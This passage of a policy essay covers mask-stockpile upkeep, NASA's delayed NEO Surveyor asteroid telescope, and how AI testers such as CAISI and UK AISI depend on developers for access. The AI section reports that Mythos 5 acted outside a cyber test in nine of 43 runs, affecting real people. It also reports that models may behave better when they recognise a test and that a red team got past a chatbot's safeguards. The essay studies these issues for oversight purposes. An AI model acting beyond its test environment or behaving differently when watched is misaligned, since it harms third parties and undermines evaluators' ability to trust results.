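The masks bought in 2020 and 2021 also need replacing, and with a five-year life they would have started to expire in 2025. At the $1 per mask assumed earlier, maintaining 420 million N95s would cost $84 million a year, about 8 percent of the 2026 budget. As in 2009, emergency money paid for the reserve, and the regular budget has to maintain it.

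The Federation of American Scientists has proposed rotating stock, which could reduce this cost. BARDA already uses a version of rotation for some drugs. The manufacturer stores the government's supply, sells it to ordinary customers before it expires and replaces it with fresh stock. This can't work for a product that only the government buys, but it could work for masks because hospitals use them every day. Officials decided not to stockpile masks because there was a commercial market for them, but selling older masks into that market could make a reserve cheaper to keep.

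Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether ASPR is replacing the masks. HHS treats some details of the stockpile's contents as sensitive, and GAO left them out of its 2022 public report. ASPR reports that the stockpile meets or exceeds all its performance targets. These cover matters such as accurate inventory records, product recalls and staff training, so the stockpile could meet them all and still have too few masks for the next pandemic.

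## Losing priority inside a larger agency: NASA's asteroid survey

CDC could not ask for more stockpile money without cutting its other programmes, and NASA's asteroid search has had a similar problem for two decades. Since the 1990s Congress has given NASA two targets for finding near-Earth objects. NASA met the first with ground-based telescopes. It missed the second by a wide margin, mainly because meeting it required a large new instrument, which had to compete for money with missions that planetary scientists valued more.

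### Two targets for one agency

In 1992 NASA reported that objects more than 1 kilometre across posed the greatest danger, and that a thorough survey could find most of them within ten years. A House committee asked for such a survey in 1994, and in 1998 NASA set up a programme office to coordinate it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). The target was to find 90 percent of these objects, and by July 2014 NASA had found 862, about 95 percent of the estimated total. The search was cheap, at about $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009. LINEAR, the New Mexico project that found the most large objects, used sensor technology from the US Air Force's space surveillance.

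The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 set a goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that NASA had found about 45 percent of them by April 2025.

| | 1 kilometre or more | 140 metres or more |
|---|---|---|
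| Origin of the target | House committee request, 1994 | Act of Congress, 2005 |
| Target | 90% within ten years | 90% by 2020 |
| Result | About 95% by July 2014 | About 45% by April 2025 |
| Average time between impacts | 1 million years | 5,000 years |

The target that NASA missed had more legal force than the one it met, so a weak mandate doesn't explain the failure.

### Why smaller asteroids need a different telescope

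Ground telescopes detect asteroids by their reflected sunlight. An asteroid 140 metres across has about one-fiftieth the surface area of a 1-kilometre one, so at the same distance it looks about 50 times fainter. To look as bright, it has to be roughly seven times closer to Earth, and most asteroids rarely come that close. There are also about 25 times as many of the smaller ones to find.

Many of the missing asteroids are also very dark. Others stay close to the Sun in the sky, where its glare hides them. An infrared telescope can find the dark ones because it detects the heat they give off when sunlight warms them. But the atmosphere blocks the infrared wavelengths that work best, so the telescope has to be in space, where it can also look closer to the Sun. Infrared also gives better estimates of size, because in visible light a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one.

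NASA plans to speed up the survey with NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across. Amy Mainzer, who leads the mission, told a House hearing in May 2025 that it could reach the 90 percent target within 10 to 12 years of starting work. NASA has said that reaching the target without the telescope would take at least 30 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025).

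In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that NASA would miss the 2020 deadline for lack of resources. It described two ways to finish by 2030. NASA could combine a space telescope with ground telescopes if speed mattered most, or use only large ground telescopes to save money. Both options required a big new instrument, but the 2005 act that set the target provided no money for one. The search budget stayed at about $4 million a year until 2009.

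### How the telescope fell behind

NASA pays for the survey through its Planetary Science Division, which also funds probes to Mars and other planets, as the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) explains. Congress wrote the survey's target into law but does not protect a separate budget for it, so the telescope had to compete with the division's other projects for money every year.

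By 2014 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, was developing an infrared camera called NEOCam, but NASA had no money for a spacecraft to carry it. Meanwhile, NASA was giving technical advice to the B612 Foundation, a private group that hoped to build its own space telescope to find asteroids.

NASA's science missions usually compete on their potential for discovery, which puts a search for hazardous asteroids at a disadvantage because it is applied science. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites a 2019 National Academies report that made this point. It also cites a forum of asteroid scientists, who said the telescope had struggled to be selected because their colleagues had a low opinion of applied work. Those colleagues may have judged the proposals fairly by scientific value, but a proposal earned little credit for meeting a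 target set by Congress.

NASA reorganised NEOCam as NEO Surveyor in 2020, but in fiscal year 2021 it did not give the project the money it had requested, and the schedule slipped. The plan for 2023 called for $174.2 million, but the president's budget requested $39.9 million. The National Space Society, which campaigned against the cut, put the request at about $50 million. After a House committee added money, the project received $90 million.

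| | Estimate of May 2021 | Commitment of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $896 million to $991 million | $1.595 billion |
| Launch | February to June 2026 | No later than June 2028 |

With less money than planned, engineers concentrated on the telescope's instrument, the riskiest part, and postponed work on the spacecraft. JPL then had to renegotiate its contracts with two suppliers. This added $136 million to the cost, more than the $84 million the budget cut had saved in 2023.

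The inspector general's office attributes the whole increase of about $600 million to funding constraints, but it traces only $136 million of that to particular contracts. The 2021 figure was an early estimate, and spacecraft costs often rise as engineers complete the design, so some of the increase might have happened without those constraints.

Congress was not the main obstacle in 2023, when the project ended up with more than twice what the president had requested. This suggests that the problem was a loss of priority rather than simply a lack of money. The evidence for other years is more mixed. A 2023 law capped most discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress votes on each year, for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. This made it harder for NASA to give the project a reserve for unexpected problems. But the NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that NASA had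 not made planetary defence a priority over the previous decade. An unpublished NASA study listed the competitors that had put planetary defence at a disadvantage, including the Perseverance rover and Mars Sample Return, a project to bring Martian rocks to Earth.

Public opinion did not prevent this. The Space Review noted that in a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12 percent said the same of sending people to the Moon. Most of the 60 percent had probably never heard of NEO Surveyor or its 2023 budget.

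### One full-time employee

In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that one executive at headquarters managed the whole asteroid programme, with no dedicated staff. In 2013 this executive had overseen 64 grants, contracts and similar awards. The annual budget grew from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, and the executive told the auditors that the programme needed at least four to six full-time staff.

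The lack of staff affected how NASA spent the money. The executive gave observatories three large grants, but the auditors thought contracts would have given NASA more control over the results. The executive explained that formal contracting was difficult without help. NASA also promised LINEAR $6.5 million over five years, although LINEAR's ability to find asteroids had declined steeply. The auditors found no fraud, but one person was involved in every stage, from choosing the recipients to checking their work.

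NASA accepted the audit's recommendations and created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, but in May 2025 the office still had only one full-time civil servant, plus part-time staff who together did the work of about three people. The office leads NASA's asteroid strategy, which contains 42 tasks. Its budget in 2023 was $135.5 million.

In July 2023 NASA's policy office drafted a study of how the agency organised planetary defence, but never released it because the office expected resistance from senior managers. NASA closed the policy office in March 2025. In September 2023 the planetary defence office wrote a proposal asking for two new posts and a more senior rank for its head. By January 2025 managers had not acted on it. One official agreed that the head's responsibilities justified the higher rank but said that posts elsewhere in NASA's science directorate came first.

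NASA's planetary defence programme also has to wait for shared equipment. It studies asteroids by radar with an antenna at Goldstone, California, that is used mainly to communicate with spacecraft, so it can examine only about 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year. The NEO Surveyor telescope will send its data to Earth through the network that includes this antenna. Demand for the network sometimes exceeds its capacity by 40 percent, and the telescope can store only about four days of observations. The network's managers told the auditors they weren't worried, but the telescope's managers were, especially about competition from crewed flights to the Moon.

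The small office has nevertheless achieved a lot. Astronomers now know of more than 38,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes, and they found over 26,000 of these between September 2014 and April 2025. NASA also has formal procedures, which it lacked in 2014, for warning the government about a possible impact. It used them in January 2025, when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1 percent. Further observations had reduced that estimate to almost zero by the end of February.

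The office's most impressive success is the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and changed its orbit. No one had moved an asteroid before. The test makes the survey more valuable, because a deflection mission needs years of warning. But NASA ran the test before it had committed the money to build the telescope that would find dangerous asteroids.

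### When will the survey finish?

A forecast needs a reliable starting point, but the two audits give different ones. The 2014 audit says that NASA had identified about 10 percent of "all asteroids 140 meters and larger", while the 2025 audit puts the share in September 2014 at 24 percent. Both figures are supposed to cover the same objects at about the same time. The 2014 audit does not explain how NASA arrived at 10 percent, so that figure may rest on a different estimate of the asteroid population or may be wrong.

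The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the starting figure. A rise from 10 to 45 percent would mean 3.3 percentage points a year, and the survey would reach 90 percent in about 2039 even without a new telescope. A rise from 24 to 45 percent would mean only 2 points a year. The second comparison is safer because both figures come from the same audit.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the population. Astronomers found nearly 500 objects of at least 140 metres in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. If they found between 400 and 500 a year throughout that period, they found between 4,200 and 5,300 in all. Those objects raised the share found by 21 percentage points, so the whole population would be between 20,000 and 25,000. If the total is 23,000, NASA still had to find about 10,000 more as of April 2025 to reach 90 percent.

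| Assumption | Year the survey reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| Completeness keeps rising by 2 points a year | About 2048 |
| Astronomers keep finding 400 objects a year | About 2051 |
| Astronomers find 3% of the remaining objects each year | About 2081 |
| NEO Surveyor launches between late 2027 and June 2028 and needs 10 to 12 years | 2037 to 2040 |

The third, more pessimistic assumption is that surveys find a fixed share of the remaining asteroids each year, so they find fewer as fewer remain. Later finds are harder because astronomers first found the bright asteroids and those that often pass close to Earth. The rest are darker, come near less often, or spend most of their time in the Sun's glare. Completeness rose from 24 to 45 percent in ten years and seven months, so the share still missing fell from 76 to 55 percent. This means surveys found about 3 percent of the remaining asteroids each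 year. At that rate, getting from 55 percent missing to 10 percent would take another 56 years.

Annual finds fell from nearly 500 to about 400, which suggests that this effect is real, although observatory officials also blamed old equipment, maintenance and weather. The telescopes and other equipment NASA uses for its surveys are on average more than 21 years old.

But the first three forecasts are probably too pessimistic, because they leave out the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy fund this large ground telescope, which will survey the southern sky for ten years. Together with NEO Surveyor, it should increase the number of known near-Earth objects about tenfold.

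NASA says NEO Surveyor should find at least two-thirds of the unknown objects over 140 metres in its first five years. That would raise the known share of objects this large from 45 to about 82 percent by 2033. The 2025 audit describes a looser requirement, which counts potentially hazardous asteroids that astronomers have already found. Even if everything goes well, NASA will reach the target at least 17 years late.

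### Did the first survey remove most of the danger?

A defender of NASA's priorities could reply that the largest objects are the most likely to end civilisation, and that NASA has already found nearly all of them. If so, it might be reasonable to take the second survey slowly.

The impact rates in the 2014 audit allow a test of this reply. Suppose an object over 1 kilometre across would kill a billion people, and one between 140 metres and 1 kilometre would kill 500,000 on average, since most would land in the sea or on thinly populated land. Suppose also that once astronomers find a dangerous object, governments have enough time to deflect it or evacuate the area.

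| | 1 kilometre or more | 140 metres to 1 kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year with no survey | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of objects found | 95% | About 45% |
| Average deaths a year from objects not yet found | 50 | 55 |

These are averages over millions of years, and in almost every year asteroids kill no one. On these assumptions, the first survey removed 950 of the 1,100 average deaths a year, or 86 percent of the danger, so the reply is right about what that survey achieved. But the smaller objects now account for about half of the remaining danger. If each of their impacts killed only 50,000 people, they would account for about a tenth of it, and the few large objects not yet found would matter much more. NEO Surveyor should help to find those too.

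Delaying the survey adds few expected deaths. Raising the share of smaller objects found from 45 to 90 percent would prevent about 45 deaths a year on average, so a two-year delay would add about 90. An object of at least 140 metres hits Earth about once in 5,000 years, so the chance of an impact between 2020 and 2040 is about 1 in 250. A government could reasonably decide that other work was more urgent.

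That argument is weaker because the delay didn't save money. NASA was still going to build the telescope, so postponing it moved the spending to later years and raised the total. It could have been sensible to build NEO Surveyor on time or not to build it at all, but it is hard to justify starting the project and then giving it half of what it needed.

Who makes the decision also matters. Congress set the target in 2005, after astronomers had found many of the largest objects. If NASA thought the deadline was not worth the cost, it could have asked Congress to change it.

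### Reporting every year to Congress

In 2022 Congress directed NASA to give priority to NEO Surveyor and to report on the survey every year until it reaches 90 percent completeness. Annual reports make it harder for an agency to put off a task unnoticed, but they suit a survey, whose completeness is easy to measure, better than most work. In 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had little or no way to measure progress on four of the eight goals in its asteroid strategy.

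The project has done better since 2022. NASA committed to its cost and launch date that November, and at the May 2025 hearing its head of science said that the telescope was on schedule and within budget. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the reporting requirement, because DART also succeeded in 2022, and planetary defence appeared for the first time in the National Academies' ten-year plan for planetary science, which strongly influences which missions NASA chooses.

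Completeness also changes too slowly to warn Congress in time. When the 2023 cut delayed NEO Surveyor by two years, the annual number would have looked normal because it depended on older telescopes. The budget gives an earlier warning, but only if Congress can see where the money goes. The inspector general's office recommended that NASA tell Congress promptly if it has to put other missions ahead of the telescope. However, The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* points out that the president's 2027 request left out what NASA had spent in the last completed year, making it hard to tell which programmes would gain or lose.

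For now, NEO Surveyor has a higher priority than most of NASA's science. The 2027 request would cut planetary science by 26 percent but still pay for the telescope. The House Appropriations Committee recommended $283.7 million for it to keep the launch on schedule, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026). That is a little less than the $305.5 million NASA had planned for 2027 in its *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

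The final amount is still uncertain. On November 12, 2026, a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In late October, NASA (2026) announced that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. The launch is scheduled for no earlier than September 2027, and NASA is still committed to launching by June 2028.

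The next loss of priority could come after the launch. Under the plan NASA published in 2025, planetary defence spending falls from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Most of that drop is expected because NASA will have finished building the telescope. But the plan leaves only about $44 million for everything other than the telescope, including the ground telescopes that must confirm the orbits of newly found asteroids. The asteroid programme had $40 million in 2014, when there were far fewer discoveries to follow up.

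## How AI testers depend on the companies they test

NASA needs money to search for asteroids, but not permission. CAISI and UK AISI can examine most of the leading AI models only if the companies that make them agree. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released one without letting UK AISI test it first, and although the institute had the staff and money for the test, it had no way to require it.

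### A test from agreement to report

A pre-deployment test begins with a voluntary agreement. CAISI announced its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before and after release, as well as other research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

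The developer then decides which model the testers get and for how long. Testers can find some flaws quickly. UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find flaws, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Other flaws may take weeks to find, so a short test can easily miss them.

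Suppose that a serious flaw takes a team *T* days to find on average, and that the team is equally likely to find it at any moment. Before the test, the testers think there is a probability *p* that the model has such a flaw. If they find nothing in *t* days, the probability that the flaw exists is still

*p* × e^(−*t*/*T*) ÷ (*p* × e^(−*t*/*T*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50 percent and *T* is 20 days, a clean result after five days lowers the probability only to 44 percent, while a clean result after 30 days lowers it to 18 percent. A company that allows only five days of testing can therefore get a clean result that means very little, even if it hides nothing.

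Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, allows more time than that, but only for models from developers who choose to take part. These developers make certain models available to the government for at most 30 days before releasing them to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards off. A public chatbot usually refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but not what the model could do if someone got around them. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, only the developer can supply this version. NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed.

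A test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, showed how much testing without safeguards can reveal. UK AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the cyber safeguards were off, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A test with the safeguards on might have missed this behaviour. The incident also showed that testing can be dangerous, and UK AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

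Testers may need information from inside the company to interpret their results. If a developer trained its model on problems similar to the test, a high score may overstate the model's ability. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a problem the UK's AI Security Institute studies. Training records could help with both problems, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

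After the test, the developer decides what to fix. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. The testers then need access to the new version to check whether the fixes worked.

The last step is publication. The New York Times reported that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published method for getting past safeguards would help criminals. Some of the institute's findings appear in the documents that developers publish with their models, but the developer chooses the wording. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements does not mention whether a company can block a CAISI report. Even without a veto, a tester who embarrasses a company may worry about getting access to its next model.

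UK AISI has published unwelcome findings despite depending on the companies it tests. It reported the Mythos 5 incident on August 4, 2026, even though this reflected badly on both Anthropic and the institute's own precautions. In October, the institute and Anthropic published their separate investigations together.

### Why a company can afford to refuse

HHS could not replace Emergent as a supplier of anthrax vaccine, but Emergent also needed HHS to buy it. AI testers don't have that kind of power, because they aren't customers. A developer that withdraws from testing can still sell its model, but the testers can no longer examine it. Testers also spend months learning how a developer's systems work, and that knowledge is worth much less if the developer leaves, so the developer can use the threat of leaving to win concessions.

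Developers have reasons to cooperate. They get a free, skilled red team, and CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings, where government experts can use weapons knowledge that companies lack. A company can also tell customers that outsiders have examined its model. These benefits are probably enough for routine cooperation, since five major developers have signed agreements with CAISI, but they are less likely to persuade a company when a test could delay an important launch.

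The clearest refusal so far seems to have had a different cause. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. According to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the company declined to submit the model to UK AISI but gave similar American organisations access. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

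Later that month, it became public that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic had announced that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad.

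The companies also launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the request to hold these back as the second blow to UK AISI in a month. The White House had dropped the request by October 11, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

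The White House's policy is a better explanation than punishment by Anthropic, because an official confirmed the policy and it applied to OpenAI too. The timing could suggest punishment, since Mythos 5.1 came out less than a month after UK AISI's report on Mythos 5. The effect on UK AISI was the same either way, because it depended on the companies for access. The companies had to consider a government with much more power over them than Britain's.

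The US government's power to restrict AI models also makes CAISI's agreements with developers less voluntary than they look. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that might need the government's approval to sell its next model has a strong reason to let CAISI test it.

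However, CAISI doesn't hold this power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only marginally involved in the export decision, although it seems to have tested the model a few days earlier. According to the article, no federal official or AI company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

Testers don't need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it and try to strip out its safeguards. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But such a test can start only after release, when a warning can no longer prevent criminals from copying the model. The strongest American models are not open-weight, so CAISI still needs the developers' consent to test them.

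### What each testing body can afford

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its funding for the year was about $15 million, which IFP, a US think tank, breaks down as $10 million from Congress and about half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for 42 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

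| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $15 million | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Probably about 30 | About 100 |
| Salary of a technical expert | About $195,000 in IFP's estimates | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The estimate of CAISI's staff is based on Transformer's report that UK AISI has more than three times as many people. A small office can lose important people quickly. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

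IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. The president requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to the lower estimate. A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most its sponsors could propose under the rules. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but Transformer reported in mid-2026 that it had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

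More money would let CAISI test more models and repeat the tests on later versions. It would also make CAISI less reliant on developers' own results, because a small team can check only some of a company's claims. But it would not give CAISI the right to see a model. Companies would still decide whether to grant access under IFP's $84 million plan, as they do with UK AISI on its existing budget.

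UK AISI has a larger budget and more public results. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, The New York Times reported. In spring 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's first Mythos model, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would need. It has published research showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions and, in 2025, its first general report on trends in AI capabilities.

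Transformer compared the documents that developers published with three recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The documents listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI did better work on those models, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because CAISI does some testing in classified settings and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments (see the next section).

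Outsiders also can't easily judge the rules for US testing. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). More than a month later, the White House had not released it, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

UK AISI and CAISI are still working out how to do the tests. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) covers UK AISI's guidance on problems that arise while developers train and evaluate models. On November 24, 2026, CAISI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much an AI model improves what a person can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Developers are likely to have the most detailed comments,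 because they run more of these tests than anyone else. Their comments could improve the guidance, but they also let developers influence the methods that CAISI will use on their own models.

### A regulator that can demand access

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It therefore does not have to rely on the companies' goodwill. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if a company's documents don't show whether the company complies with the law, or if officials need to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

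A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe.

These powers would have helped UK AISI in September, but they have limits. The act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, so the Commission's powers mostly apply after release. A company can also delay its European launch, which wouldn't make the model safer elsewhere. And the Commission needs people who know how to test the models it can access. An inspector with the source code but little experience might miss a flaw that UK AISI's red team would find in a day.

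A regulator can get what the law specifies, but the threat of a fine could also make a company less willing to give other help during a test. A developer risks little by giving UK AISI extra information, because the institute can't punish it, whereas the Commission could use the same information as evidence against the developer. This is a reason to keep a separate testing body even where a regulator exists, provided the testing body has guaranteed access.

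### Staff who came from the laboratories

Both testing bodies hire people who have built the kind of model they now examine. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, led OpenAI's governance team. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

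The agencies probably could not do without such people. IFP points out that companies keep much of what they know about their strongest models secret, and that officials who brief policymakers often lack the expertise to answer detailed questions. Testers must also know how to get the best performance from a model, since a clumsy attempt may make a dangerous model look harmless. Few people learn to do this outside the companies. Such people are also expensive to hire. According to The New York Times, some UK AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars to work there.

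Testers hired from AI companies may bring the companies' assumptions with them. They may have friends at the company whose model they are testing, and they may want to work there again. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI, according to a biographical note in Tech Policy Press, now runs an AI company. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities and calls for public, standardised testing tools. A former official who moves into industry therefore does not necessarily defend it or argue for gentler tests.

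Financial conflicts are the easiest to remove. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded and chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company's value later rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to possibly $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain. Richard Danzig, by contrast, remained a director of a company developing an anthrax drug while he advised the government about anthrax. An agency can also stop employees from testing their former employer's models, but this is harder for an office of about 30 people, which may have only one or two experts on a particular risk.

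Former AI lab staff may sell their shares, but that doesn't change how they think. If they have a shared bias, it may affect their choice of which dangers to look for more than their reports on a particular model. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. These risks are serious, but they are also the ones developers discuss most. Someone from a consumer agency or a trade union might have chosen others.

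The public record gives little reason to think these testers go easy on their former employers. UK AISI has found gaps in models from every major company it has tested, and it publicised Mythos 5's misconduct. But the record contains only what the testers looked for and were willing to publish, so it can't rule out bias in what they choose to test. An agency could check for such bias by having people who haven't worked at AI companies choose some of the risks to examine, then comparing what the two groups find.

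CAISI's official duties may also conflict, because it tests models from the companies for which it is the government's point of contact. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also gave it the job of opposing foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. An office that represents American developers abroad may find it awkward to publish evidence that their models are dangerous. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main purpose is economic growth. But there is no proof that companies asked for this combination of duties, so the arrangement doesn't by itself meet the definition of capture.

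### Who should pay an outside evaluator?

Governments could leave more of the testing to private organisations. The Great American AI Act would direct CAISI to license independent bodies to audit models and would require the largest developers to hire one, though developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The requirement would still change the bargaining between developers and auditors, because developers could no longer refuse to be audited, even though they could choose their auditor.

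The weakness of this plan is that the company would pick the auditor. If one auditor is known to be strict and another lenient, a developer that wants a quick approval will prefer the lenient one, and every auditor will know it. CAISI could withdraw a bad auditor's licence, but it would first have to repeat some of the auditor's tests, and it would need more staff to do that. Alternatively, all developers could pay a fee and the government could assign an auditor to each, so a strict auditor wouldn't lose customers.

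Some outside evaluators already try to avoid taking developers' money. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has said that companies don't pay it for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. These gifts are less worrying than a fee, but the evaluator still can't do the test without them.

The government already funds research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint some of them to check the government's own assessments under EO 14409. It proposes this because the director of the National Security Agency currently both sets the standard for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it. The centres would have no financial reason to please a developer, since their contracts restrict work for other clients. But they might be slower to criticise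 the agencies that fund them, and they would still need the developer to hand over the model.

IFP suggests a nonprofit foundation that could raise money from industry and charities to support NIST, including CAISI. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships, while Congress would continue to fund CAISI's core work. The money would help an office with $15 million, but it could also make the companies that CAISI tests some of its most important donors. A rule against gifts from companies with models under test would reduce this problem but exclude many of the most likely donors.

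### How much influence do AI companies have?

Research on the influence of AI companies mostly concerns legislation and regulation rather than testing. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on US AI policy what capture by the industry would look like and how companies might achieve it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all.

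The study gives a good list of the ways companies can exert influence, but it can't show how much influence they had, because it relies on what seventeen people had seen or suspected. Policy has also changed a lot since then. The concern about information applies most directly to testing, because a developer knows far more about its model than any official does.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examined how experts appointed by the Commission drafted a code of practice to accompany the AI Act. The groups reported that model developers had separate workshops with the drafters, while civil society organisations had fewer opportunities to take part. This is evidence that developers had better access, but showing capture would also require evidence that they used it to weaken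 the code. Some contact was necessary because the developers would have to follow the code.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from journalists. Transformer described the US decision to restrict Mythos and Fable as the result of a struggle between officials and several business leaders who had the president's attention. Some officials pressed for the restrictions to end, and others argued for demands that suited the industry. This is evidence that business leaders took part in the decision. But the restrictions were bad for Anthropic, so even a large AI company could not be sure of getting its way.

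The companies' control over testers' access is well documented, but no public evidence shows that a developer has persuaded CAISI or UK AISI to soften a finding. Such evidence would be hard to obtain because many of the findings are confidential. If the testing bodies published the length of each test, the versions of the model they received and any information the company refused to provide, outsiders could see when a developer had become less cooperative. Publishing these details would not reveal any dangerous techniques.

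Critics also accuse AI companies of wanting too much regulation. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law for the most advanced developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

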